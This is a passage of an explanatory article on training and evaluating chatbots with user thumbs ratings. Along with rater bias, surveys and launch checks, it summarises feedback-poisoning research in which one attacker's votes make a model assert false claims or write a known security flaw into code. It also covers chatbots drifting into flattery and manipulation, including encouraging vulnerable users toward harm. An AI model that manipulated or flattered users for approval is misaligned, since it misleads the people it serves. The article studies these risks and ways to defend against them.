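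Williams and colleagues argue that a model can learn to give harmful answers even if only a small minority of real users reward them. It seems likely that some users do, given Anthropic's finding that users gave more thumbs-ups to conversations with potential for distorting their beliefs or actions. Williams and colleagues also point out that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm came from some of the few platforms publicly known to train on user feedback. These cases suggest a link, but there are too few to show that the training was responsible.

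Another argument by Williams and colleagues has since weakened, because they supported it with experiments by Wen and colleagues whose results are now in serious doubt.

The more recent *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes experiments with real people in the United States, the United Kingdom and India, using conversations about public policy, finance and health. The experiments measure how often a model uses manipulative tactics and whether these change people's beliefs and decisions. Such tests could detect a manipulative model, but they don't show whether thumbs ratings would make a model manipulative.

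### One user's votes

Some raters may be trying to mislead the model, unlike gameable users, who are sincere. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) showed in a laboratory test that one person's votes could change the answers a model gives to everyone. The attacker could only write prompts and rate the answers. In outline, the attacker got the model to produce a false statement and then approved it. The researchers mixed these ratings with ordinary feedback, trained an open seven-billion-parameter model on the mixture, and asked it about the same subject in new conversations.

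When 200 of 2,000 ratings were dishonest, the model chose a false claim about an imaginary animal in 65% of multiple-choice questions, up from 5%. For false financial news, the figure rose from 34% to about 81%. The model's score on a general knowledge test hardly changed, so a company checking only such scores would have missed the problem.

Adding honest feedback didn't help much. When the researchers mixed 100 dishonest ratings with 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false news 73% of the time. They suggest this is because the dishonest ratings all favor the same claim, while the ordinary ones are about other subjects and don't correct it.

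The attack was much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. With up to 5,000 ratings, even when 40% were dishonest, it reverted to its original answers about the imaginary animal and the news. With 5,000 dishonest ratings out of 10,000, it gave false answers only 16% of the time. The exception was computer code, where just 200 dishonest ratings led the model to write a known security flaw into 60% of its programs. This may be because ratings can more easily reinforce a mistake the model already tends to make than override a fact it has learned.

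Hillel and colleagues also repeated the attack with DPO, which trains on pairs of answers. They call the results comparable, but the effects they report look far smaller, at about 11% on multiple-choice questions and 5% on open ones. They couldn't test commercial chatbots, whose makers may filter feedback in ways outsiders can't see.

Dishonest feedback is a familiar problem in other products. Bursztein's overview *Attacks against machine learning* (2018), based on work at Google, describes spammers who reported huge numbers of spam emails as "not spam" to mislead Gmail's filter. Google saw at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018. In 2017, users of the forum 4chan also left thousands of one-star ratings for CNN's app to lower its ranking in app stores.

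### Why a few raters count for so much

When most people never click, each person who does supplies a larger share of the ratings. In the earlier example of 1,000 people, the five habitual raters left 50 ratings each and everyone else left about 100 altogether, so each of the five supplied 14% of the total. If everyone had rated every answer, each would have supplied 0.1%.

One way to measure this concentration is to calculate how many equally active raters would produce it:

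$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i k_i\right)^2}{\sum_i k_i^2}$$

Here *k_i* is the number of ratings that person *i* left. If the other 100 ratings came from 100 different people, the result is 350² / (5 × 50² + 100), or about 9.7. The 350 ratings would then come from 105 people but be about as concentrated as if ten people had left 35 each.

Ratings on rare subjects are even easier to manipulate. Suppose a chatbot gives a million answers, 2,000 of them about one small company, and users rate 0.6% of all answers. The answers about the company get about 12 ratings. A competitor who adds 20 thumbs-downs supplies 62.5% of the ratings on that subject but only 0.3% of all the chatbot's ratings, so the overall approval rate would barely move.

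### Helpers and trolls

Meta's BlenderBot team tried to separate helpful users from trolls automatically (Ju, Xu and colleagues, 2022, *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*). They started with messages that paid workers had labeled safe or unsafe, and invented users who supplied these labels. Half were helpers, who always labeled correctly. The other half were trolls, who in the standard version reversed 80% of their labels. The task was to train a classifier to recognize unsafe messages using 200 of these labels.

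The filters train a model on part of the data, use it to predict the labels in the rest, and look for disagreement. A filter can remove individual labels that disagree with the prediction, everything from a user who disagrees too often, or both. Another version gives each label a trust score:

$$\text{score} = \alpha f + (1-\alpha)g$$

Here *f* measures how well the label matches the prediction, *g* is the average match for the same user's other labels, and *α* sets their relative weight. With *α* at 0.5, a doubtful label with a match of 0.4 scores 0.65 if the user's other labels average 0.9, and 0.3 if they average 0.2.

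The table shows how often the final classifier was wrong. "Gaslight" trolls submit only unsafe messages that are hard to recognize and label them all as safe.

| Filter | Standard trolls | Gaslight trolls | Helpers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 21% | 4% |
| Remove suspicious labels | 19% | 31% | 5% |
| Remove suspicious users | 23% | 38% | 6% |
| Remove both | 12% | 28% | 5% |
| Trust score | 15% | 30% | 4% |
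| Perfect removal of troll data | 8% | 5% | 4% |

Checking both the label and the user's record worked well against standard trolls, but all these filters did more harm than good against gaslight trolls. One likely reason is that nobody else had labeled such difficult messages correctly, so there were no correct labels to offset the trolls' false ones. The attack by Hillel and colleagues could cause the same problem, since the attacker may be the only person rating responses on a subject.

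Xu and colleagues used one of these filters on 94,428 thumbs ratings from BlenderBot 3 users. They trained a reward model on the ratings and tested it on messages that three paid annotators had all judged the same way. Removing users who often disagreed with the model raised its accuracy only from 80.7% to 82.0%. Training on 22,928 labels from paid annotators instead gave 88.8%, and adding the filtered thumbs ratings raised that to 89.2%. The test favors the paid labels because annotators also supplied the correct answers.

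Hostile users could still be honest raters. In conversations with many offensive messages, annotators approved 80.9% of the answers that users had liked and 76.6% of those that users hadn't rated. In ordinary conversations, the figures were 91.7% and 84.8%. The ratings from hostile conversations were less informative, but Xu and colleagues concluded that much of this feedback was genuine. A company that discarded all of it would lose honest complaints from rude users.

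### Limits, filters and honest minorities

Bursztein recommends limiting how many examples each user can contribute, or giving each additional example less weight. In the example with five habitual raters, a limit of three ratings per person would cut their share from 71% to 13%. Weighting each person by the square root of their number of ratings would cut it to 26%. Neither rule requires the company to judge who is honest. But the three-rating limit discards 235 of the 350 ratings, and some habitual raters may be experts who carefully check every answer in their field.

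Limits also encourage attackers to open more accounts. With three ratings per account, 100 dishonest votes would take 34 accounts. That is only a small obstacle, since Bursztein describes busy black markets in accounts and internet addresses. Limits also do nothing about gameable users, who may each leave a single sincere thumbs-up.

Reliability estimates pose a greater risk to honest minorities. Suppose most people like answers with tables, but users with screen readers find them hard to follow and give them a thumbs-down. A model without data on who uses a screen reader will predict approval. A screen-reader user who mostly rates answers with tables will then disagree with most of its predictions, and the filter will flag that person as a troll. Removing those ratings raises the approval rate and makes tables look even more popular.

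The experiments by Ju and colleagues can't measure the danger of filtering out honest raters who disagree, because their helpers were always right by design. Even so, when their best filter faced standard trolls, 46% of the labels it removed were not troll labels. Real opinions may have no correct label, and two honest people can disagree about the same answer. Disagreement is better evidence against a rater when the company can check the answer independently, for example by running a program. For matters of taste, the company should at least check whether its filter mostly removes people who share a language or a need.

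Anomaly checks flag unusual patterns, such as a burst of identical votes from new accounts. They can catch a clumsy attack, but a sudden rise in thumbs-downs may also mean that the chatbot has become worse. A company that automatically deleted these ratings could erase the first sign of another bad update. It is safer to hold them back from training while someone reads the conversations.

Researchers have also looked for guarantees that hold without identifying the attacker. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (2025) develops a way to certify how well learning withstands an attacker who adapts during training. It applies the method only to a simple linear reward model, so the method is not yet ready to protect a chatbot.

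Because any of these defenses can fail, the company also needs to check the trained model. Bursztein suggests running the old and new versions on the same traffic and comparing the results, and Williams and colleagues recommend inspecting answers to the kinds of prompts used in training. Only the company can do this thoroughly, since outsiders don't have the conversations. It should look for the groups of users or subjects where answers have changed most, because an overall average would hide those changes. In the invented example with gameable users, overall approval rises by only 0.8 points, while the share of those users who get harmful encouragement rises from zero to 100%.

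## What ratings reveal, and how their bias can be reduced

Thumbs ratings have an advantage over tests a company writes itself because they come from people who needed the answer for something. Staff write tests for the faults they can imagine, but a user who wants a packing list and gets an essay on luggage can use one click to flag a fault that nobody had thought to test for.

A company that tested its chatbot only for factual errors would probably miss most of what its users dislike. *UXBench* (Hong, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Tencent and Hong Kong Polytechnic University, used a language model to identify the main fault in each of 1,000 answers that had displeased users of a Chinese AI assistant. The main fault was wordiness or repetition in 34% of the answers, an unfinished task in 25%, a misunderstood request in 12% and a factual error in only 11%. The model inferred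 these faults from the transcripts, with some human checking, and users did not give their own reasons.

### Predicting what users dislike

If a model could determine from a transcript whether the user was pleased, companies would hardly need ratings. Hong and colleagues gave 26 models 2,000 answers, half of which had pleased the user, and asked them to identify which ones had. They also trained a Tencent model for the task on about 17,000 answers that users had explicitly rated. The table shows how often some of these models were right.

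| Model | All answers | Liked answers | Disliked answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 75.3% | 89.1% | 61.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 75.0% | 85.0% | 65.1% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 55.6% | 99.7% | 11.6% |
| Tencent's trained model | 77.2% | 82.1% | 72.4% |

All 26 untrained models overestimated how often the answers pleased users. The true figure was 50%, but Claude Opus 4.7, the best of them, in effect predicted 64%, and DeepSeek V3 predicted 94%. A company that replaced its ratings with such a judge would greatly overestimate user satisfaction. Hong and colleagues suspect that models tend to look for factual errors and miss wordiness or a tactless tone. Asking the models to first work out who the user was and what they wanted raised accuracy by about 4.5 points on average, while asking them to reason step by step gave small and inconsistent gains.

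Training on feedback helped less than it appears to from the table. With 2,000 answers, the trained model's 1.9-point lead over Claude could be chance. The trained model correctly rejected many more of the disliked answers but also wrongly rejected more of the liked ones, so it may mostly have learned to be stricter.

People, like the models, could not reliably tell from the transcript what the user had thought of an answer. Three experts from customer service call centers each judged 50 answers, and they were right 66%, 68% and 74% of the time. At least two of them recognized disliked answers more often than liked ones, while the models did the opposite, but there were too few cases to be confident in this difference.

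These percentages should be read with caution, partly because disliked answers made up half the test, which is unlikely in everyday use. If users disliked one answer in ten, the trained model would flag about 23% of all answers, and about 70% of the flagged ones would have pleased the user. The model could help staff choose which conversations to read, but its flags can't replace complaints.

The other is that the "disliked" labels may not all record a click. In a sample of 40,000 sessions, Hong and colleagues found 65 explicit dislikes. They also used automatic rules, with a language model checking the results, to find signs of dissatisfaction in what users did next:

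- 10,337 repeated questions
- 4,773 rephrased questions
- 756 cases where the user moved on too fast to have read the answer
- 199 complaints
- 187 dismissals

At that rate, 70,000 sessions would contain only about 114 dislikes, yet Hong and colleagues drew thousands of negative cases from a pool of just over 70,000 interactions. They probably chose the pool for its feedback, since they used 4,900 of its prompts in a separate test, where models write new answers, and state that every original answer had received explicit negative feedback. They don't say how many of the 1,000 disliked answers in the prediction test were labeled from clicks rather than inferred dissatisfaction. A repeated question is a much weaker sign of dissatisfaction than a dislike, since the user may just want another version.

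### ChatGPT's satisfaction classifier

OpenAI has also tried to measure satisfaction without thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) covers use of the consumer product up to July 2025. According to Solveo's summary of the study, *How People Actually Use ChatGPT?*, a classifier used each user's next message to label the preceding interaction as good, bad or unknown. Good interactions were about three times as common as bad ones in late 2024 and more than four times as common by July 2025. At Google, where a model labeled the tone of developers' messages, negative messages outnumbered positive ones seven to one. The contrast shows how much an inferred satisfaction rate depends on the method. It doesn't mean that ChatGPT was better, because the users and the labels differed.

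The classifier and users' direct feedback both rated "Asking" messages, in which people want information or advice, higher than other kinds, according to a passage from the study that Belshaw quotes in *Asking, Doing, or Expressing?*. This agreement is some evidence that the classifier picks up what users think, but not that the answers were correct. Both measures come from the user, usually soon after reading, so an answer that misled the user would do well on both.

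It is harder to tell whether the classifier is right about individual conversations. Thoughtful Technologist's *How People Use ChatGPT*, a critique of the study, notes that the researchers validated their classifiers on just 149 public conversations. Agreement between human judges was 0.46 on the topic of a conversation but 0.13, barely above chance, on the quality of the interaction. If people reading the same transcript can't agree on whether it went well, their judgments aren't a firm standard for a classifier. The user's own rating is then valuable, because only the user knows what they thought of the answer.

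### What a comment adds to a click

A user who gives a thumbs-down signals that something was wrong with the answer, and may explain what in a written comment. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) measured how much the explanation helps. They took strong answers to 500 hard prompts and had a model plant errors in them, for example by swapping cause and effect or deleting an essential detail. Two models, one of which had also planted the errors, then tried to improve the faulty answers, with or without a comment. The table shows how often they repaired the planted error.

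| Comment | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3-8B (a much smaller model) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| States that the answer is wrong | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| Names the problem | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| Explains how to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

The feedback most like a thumbs-down, a bare statement that the answer is wrong, added 3 to 10 percentage points, compared with 9 to 32 for a full explanation. A real thumbs-down is probably less useful, because every answer in the experiment contained an error. Users may also click thumbs-down because an answer is too long, or by mistake.

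Don-Yehiya and colleagues also used 1,000 complaints from real conversations. Gemini 3 Flash resolved 89% of the issues with the complaint and 70% without it, while Qwen3-8B resolved 53% with it and 26% without. These figures are less certain because the automatic check for whether an issue was resolved agreed only weakly with human reviewers on the real conversations, though it agreed well on the planted errors.

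Before this test, the researchers had a model discard complaints that wouldn't apply to everyone asking the same question. For example, someone might ask for a pasta recipe and then object that it isn't vegan. The model kept only 48% of the complaints. The rest could help a chatbot serve the users who made them, but training on them would teach it to treat one person's preferences as everyone's.

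Answers that take users' complaints into account don't always make better training data. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write new answers to prompts where users had complained, once with the complaint and once from the original prompt alone. They then trained two small models on each set of answers. On MT-Bench, which has short questions, one of the models, Vicuna-7B, scored higher when trained on the answers written with the complaints (6.7 and 6.9 for two collections of chats, against 6.5 and 6.4). On WildBench, which has longer and more complex questions, it scored lower when trained on those answers (24.5 and 23.4, against 28.7 and 28.0), and lower than the 26.0 it scored before this training.

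The researchers also tried a method closer to training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. They used KTO to favor praised answers over criticized ones, ignoring what users had written. Vicuna-7B's MT-Bench score barely changed, and its WildBench score fell to 21.3 on one collection and 24.3 on the other. Mistral-7B, the other model, mostly improved, but by much less than when it learned from GPT-4o-mini's answers.

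The graders may be part of the problem. Don-Yehiya and colleagues examined cases where Gemini 3 Flash had repaired a planted error with the comment and failed without it. A stronger model, acting as judge, preferred the repaired answer only 55% of the time, and 34% of the time in the real conversations. The judge seemed swayed by style, and judges in general did worse on errors that a model couldn't fix unaided. Liu and colleagues also used models as graders, so they may have underestimated how useful the complaints were.

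Don-Yehiya and colleagues expect the benefit to carry over to training, but they didn't train any models. So there is fair evidence that written complaints contain information models lack, but no good evidence yet that training on it reliably improves them. The case for clicks is weaker because they contain much less information.

### Asking a random sample

A company can reduce self-selection by picking a small share of answers at random and showing a question under each, such as "Did this solve your problem?" Habitual raters then have no more influence than anyone else, and users who would never look for the thumbs buttons get a chance to respond.

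Asking about a random sample of answers reduces bias only if most people reply. Suppose a company asks about 10,000 random answers, 70% of which satisfied the user, and dissatisfied users are 10 percentage points more likely to reply. The replies will then understate satisfaction, and the error will be larger when fewer people reply.

| | Few people reply | Most people reply |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied users who reply | 20% | 80% |
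| Dissatisfied users who reply | 30% | 90% |
| Total replies | 2,300 | 8,300 |
| Approval among replies | 60.9% | 67.5% |
| Possible true satisfaction | 14% to 91% | 56% to 73% |

The range in the last row requires no assumptions about the people who didn't reply. The lower limit applies if they were all dissatisfied, and the upper limit applies if they were all satisfied. The company has learned almost nothing for certain from its 2,300 replies, although the usual margin of error would be only about 2 percentage points.

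It is therefore better to ask fewer people and put more effort into getting each reply. If the company had asked about only 500 answers and got the higher reply rates, it would have about 415 replies. The margin of error would be 4.5 points, but the estimate would typically be much closer to the truth than one from the 2,300 replies. To encourage replies, the company could keep the question to one tap and rarely show it to the same person.

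It could also let people answer without sharing their conversation. One blogger, who pays extra for plans with stronger privacy promises, never clicks ChatGPT's thumbs because a click may allow OpenAI to train on the whole chat. The blogger's post, *Assume that “How is Claude doing this session?” is a privacy loophole*, advises readers to ignore Claude's question as well. One blogger is little evidence of how many people feel this way, but anyone who does will be missing from a random sample too, along with their chats about health or money.

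Even if every user rated every answer, the ratings would still be biased by users' approval of flattery. Changing the wording of the rating question can help a little, since "Did the code run?" is harder to answer wrongly than "Did you like this answer?"

### Weighting the replies

A company can weight survey replies, as it can clicks, so that replies from groups that rarely respond count for more. Meta explained in January 2026 that it does this for Reels, Facebook's short videos. Every day, it selects some viewing sessions at random and asks viewers to answer "To what extent does this video match your interests?" on a scale from 1 to 5. It then weights the answers to correct for how it drew the sample and for who didn't respond.

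Judging by the survey answers, only 48.3% of the videos that Meta's earlier rules had picked out as matching a viewer's interests did match them. Meta trained a small model to predict the survey answers, and in offline tests 63.2% of the videos it picked out were matches. Meta then used the predictions to help rank videos. In an A/B test with over 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ones fell by 6.8% and total engagement rose by 5.2%.

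In this example, Meta used a few direct answers to correct a large amount of click data. But it doesn't give the survey's response rate, and it lists bias in how it samples and delivers the survey as an unsolved problem. The better survey ratings are also weaker evidence of improvement than a separate measure would be, because they come from the same question that the model learned to predict.

As with clicks, weighting can't make up for missing dissatisfied viewers if they reply less often than satisfied ones in the same group.

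The example also applies only partly to chatbots. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) treats questionnaire answers as a direct reflection of users' true satisfaction. That is reasonable for videos, since viewers are the authority on what interests them. But someone can be truly satisfied with wrong tax advice, so even an accurate measure of satisfaction doesn't show whether a chatbot's answer was correct.

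### Reasons, tasks and groups

Asking for a reason after a thumbs-down makes the click less ambiguous, but it doesn't correct for self-selection in who clicks. It may even add to it, because only some of those who click will explain. The company should therefore record the thumb first and keep the reason optional. A list of reasons should include the faults people complain about, such as "too long", which was apparently the most common fault in the Tencent data.

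Companies have less reason to ask users to explain a thumbs-up than a thumbs-down, but the answers might be more revealing. If users can choose between "I checked it and it was right", "It helped me finish" and "It was encouraging", the company gets some idea of why they liked the response. People will sometimes misreport their reasons, and few will say that they liked being flattered. Even so, it would be useful to know if more users were choosing "It was encouraging" while no more were choosing "I checked it and it was right".

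Reporting results by task helps avoid mistaking a change in how people use a chatbot for a change in its quality. According to Solveo, the ratio of good to bad interactions in the ChatGPT study was over 7 for self-expression, 2.7 for technical help and 1.7 for multimedia. Chatterji and colleagues found that the share of messages unrelated to work grew from 53% to more than 70%. A company can correct for such shifts by calculating the approval rate for each task and averaging the rates with the same weights every month.

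Breaking results down by language, device or how long someone has used the product can also reveal harm to a minority that an average would hide. But results for small groups are noisy. A group with 100 ratings has a margin of error of up to 10 points, and among 40 groups, about two will show a "significant" change by chance. An odd result in one group is a reason to collect more data and read that group's conversations before acting on it.

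### Checking the answers people liked

Checking whether the answers were right is the only remedy here that deals directly with mistaken approval. Reviewers take a random sample of liked, disliked and unrated answers, without seeing the ratings, and verify what they can by running code, looking up sources or redoing the math. If 15% of the liked answers turn out to be wrong, the company knows that its users are missing errors and can find out on which subjects. The sample includes unrated answers because they make up nearly all of the traffic. Reviewers should also look for liked answers that complied with a harmful request, since Liu and colleagues found that users praised some answers of this kind.

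Advice about a quarrel can't be checked against a correct answer, but a company can test it for flattery by describing the same quarrel twice, once from each side. If the chatbot tells both people they were entirely right, at least one of the answers is wrong.

Using models as judges is cheaper but risky, because a model may favor answers from its own developer's models. When Hong and colleagues had GPT-5.2 compare answers from GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, it chose GPT-5.1's 81% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro, judging the same pair, chose its own answers 84% of the time. A company should at least use judges from several developers and test them on answers that people have already checked.

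### A launch decision, step by step

Suppose a team runs an A/B test of a new version in which each version gives a million answers. The old one gets 4,000 thumbs-ups and 2,000 thumbs-downs, an approval rate of 66.7%. The new one gets 5,200 and 1,900, which is 73.2%. The team decided before the test which results would stop the launch, because that is much harder to do fairly once everyone has seen a gain of 6.5 points. (All the numbers in this example are invented.)

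The team begins by reading a few hundred of the new version's thumbs-downs, which takes about a day and needs no statistics. If it finds a serious new fault, such as recommending a dangerous dose of a common medicine, it delays the launch until it has fixed the fault, regardless of the rating totals. In this case, it finds no such fault.

It then looks at the counts behind the approval rate. Thumbs-ups have risen by 30%, thumbs-downs have fallen by 5%, and the response rate has gone from 0.60% to 0.71%. More satisfied users, or the same number clicking more readily, could explain this. The team also recalculates the result with each person counted once, to make sure that a handful of habitual raters didn't produce it. The gain survives, so the team breaks it down by task:

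| Task | Old version: ups / downs | Approval | New version: ups / downs | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical help | 930 / 570 | 62.0% | 930 / 570 | 62.0% |
| Factual questions | 1,700 / 800 | 68.0% | 1,710 / 790 | 68.4% |
| Personal advice | 1,370 / 630 | 68.5% | 2,560 / 540 | 82.6% |

Nearly all the new thumbs-ups are for personal advice, where users have the most trouble checking an answer and the most reason to want a particular one. Ratings haven't improved for technical help, where users can often test the answer. This pattern should worry the team, but it doesn't prove that the chatbot is flattering users, because its advice may have improved.

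Next, the team randomly picks 2,000 advice answers from each version and asks the users who received them whether the answer helped. About 60% reply, and 78% of those who got the new version say yes, compared with 74% for the old one. Users probably like the new advice better, though by less than the thumbs ratings suggested. If the difference had vanished, the team would no longer have had evidence that users preferred the new version, but it might still have had good reason to launch it.

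In the last and decisive check, the team takes 400 random prompts for personal advice and generates an answer from each version. Reviewers who don't know which version wrote which answer mark every one that supports a false claim or endorses something it shouldn't. They mark 40 answers from the old version (10%) and 72 from the new one (18%). The 8-point difference has a margin of error of about 5 points, so it is very unlikely to be chance.

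That result should stop the launch no matter how many thumbs-ups the model gets, because users also give thumbs-ups for unjustified agreement. After its April 2025 update, OpenAI promised that such problems would block a launch even if A/B results looked good.

The team should be just as careful with a reassuring result. With only 100 prompts, the same rise from 10% to 18% would have fallen within the margin of error, and the team would have found no significant difference. It is safer to launch only if the check rules out an increase above a small limit, such as 2 percentage points. Even if both versions failed on exactly 10% of prompts, ruling out a 2-point increase would take about 1,700 prompts, or fewer if they tended to fail on the same ones.

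After stopping the launch, the team looks for the change that made the advice more agreeable, removes or weakens it, and repeats the checks. The team uses new prompts for the blind review, because a version adjusted until it passes on the old 400 may do well only on those.
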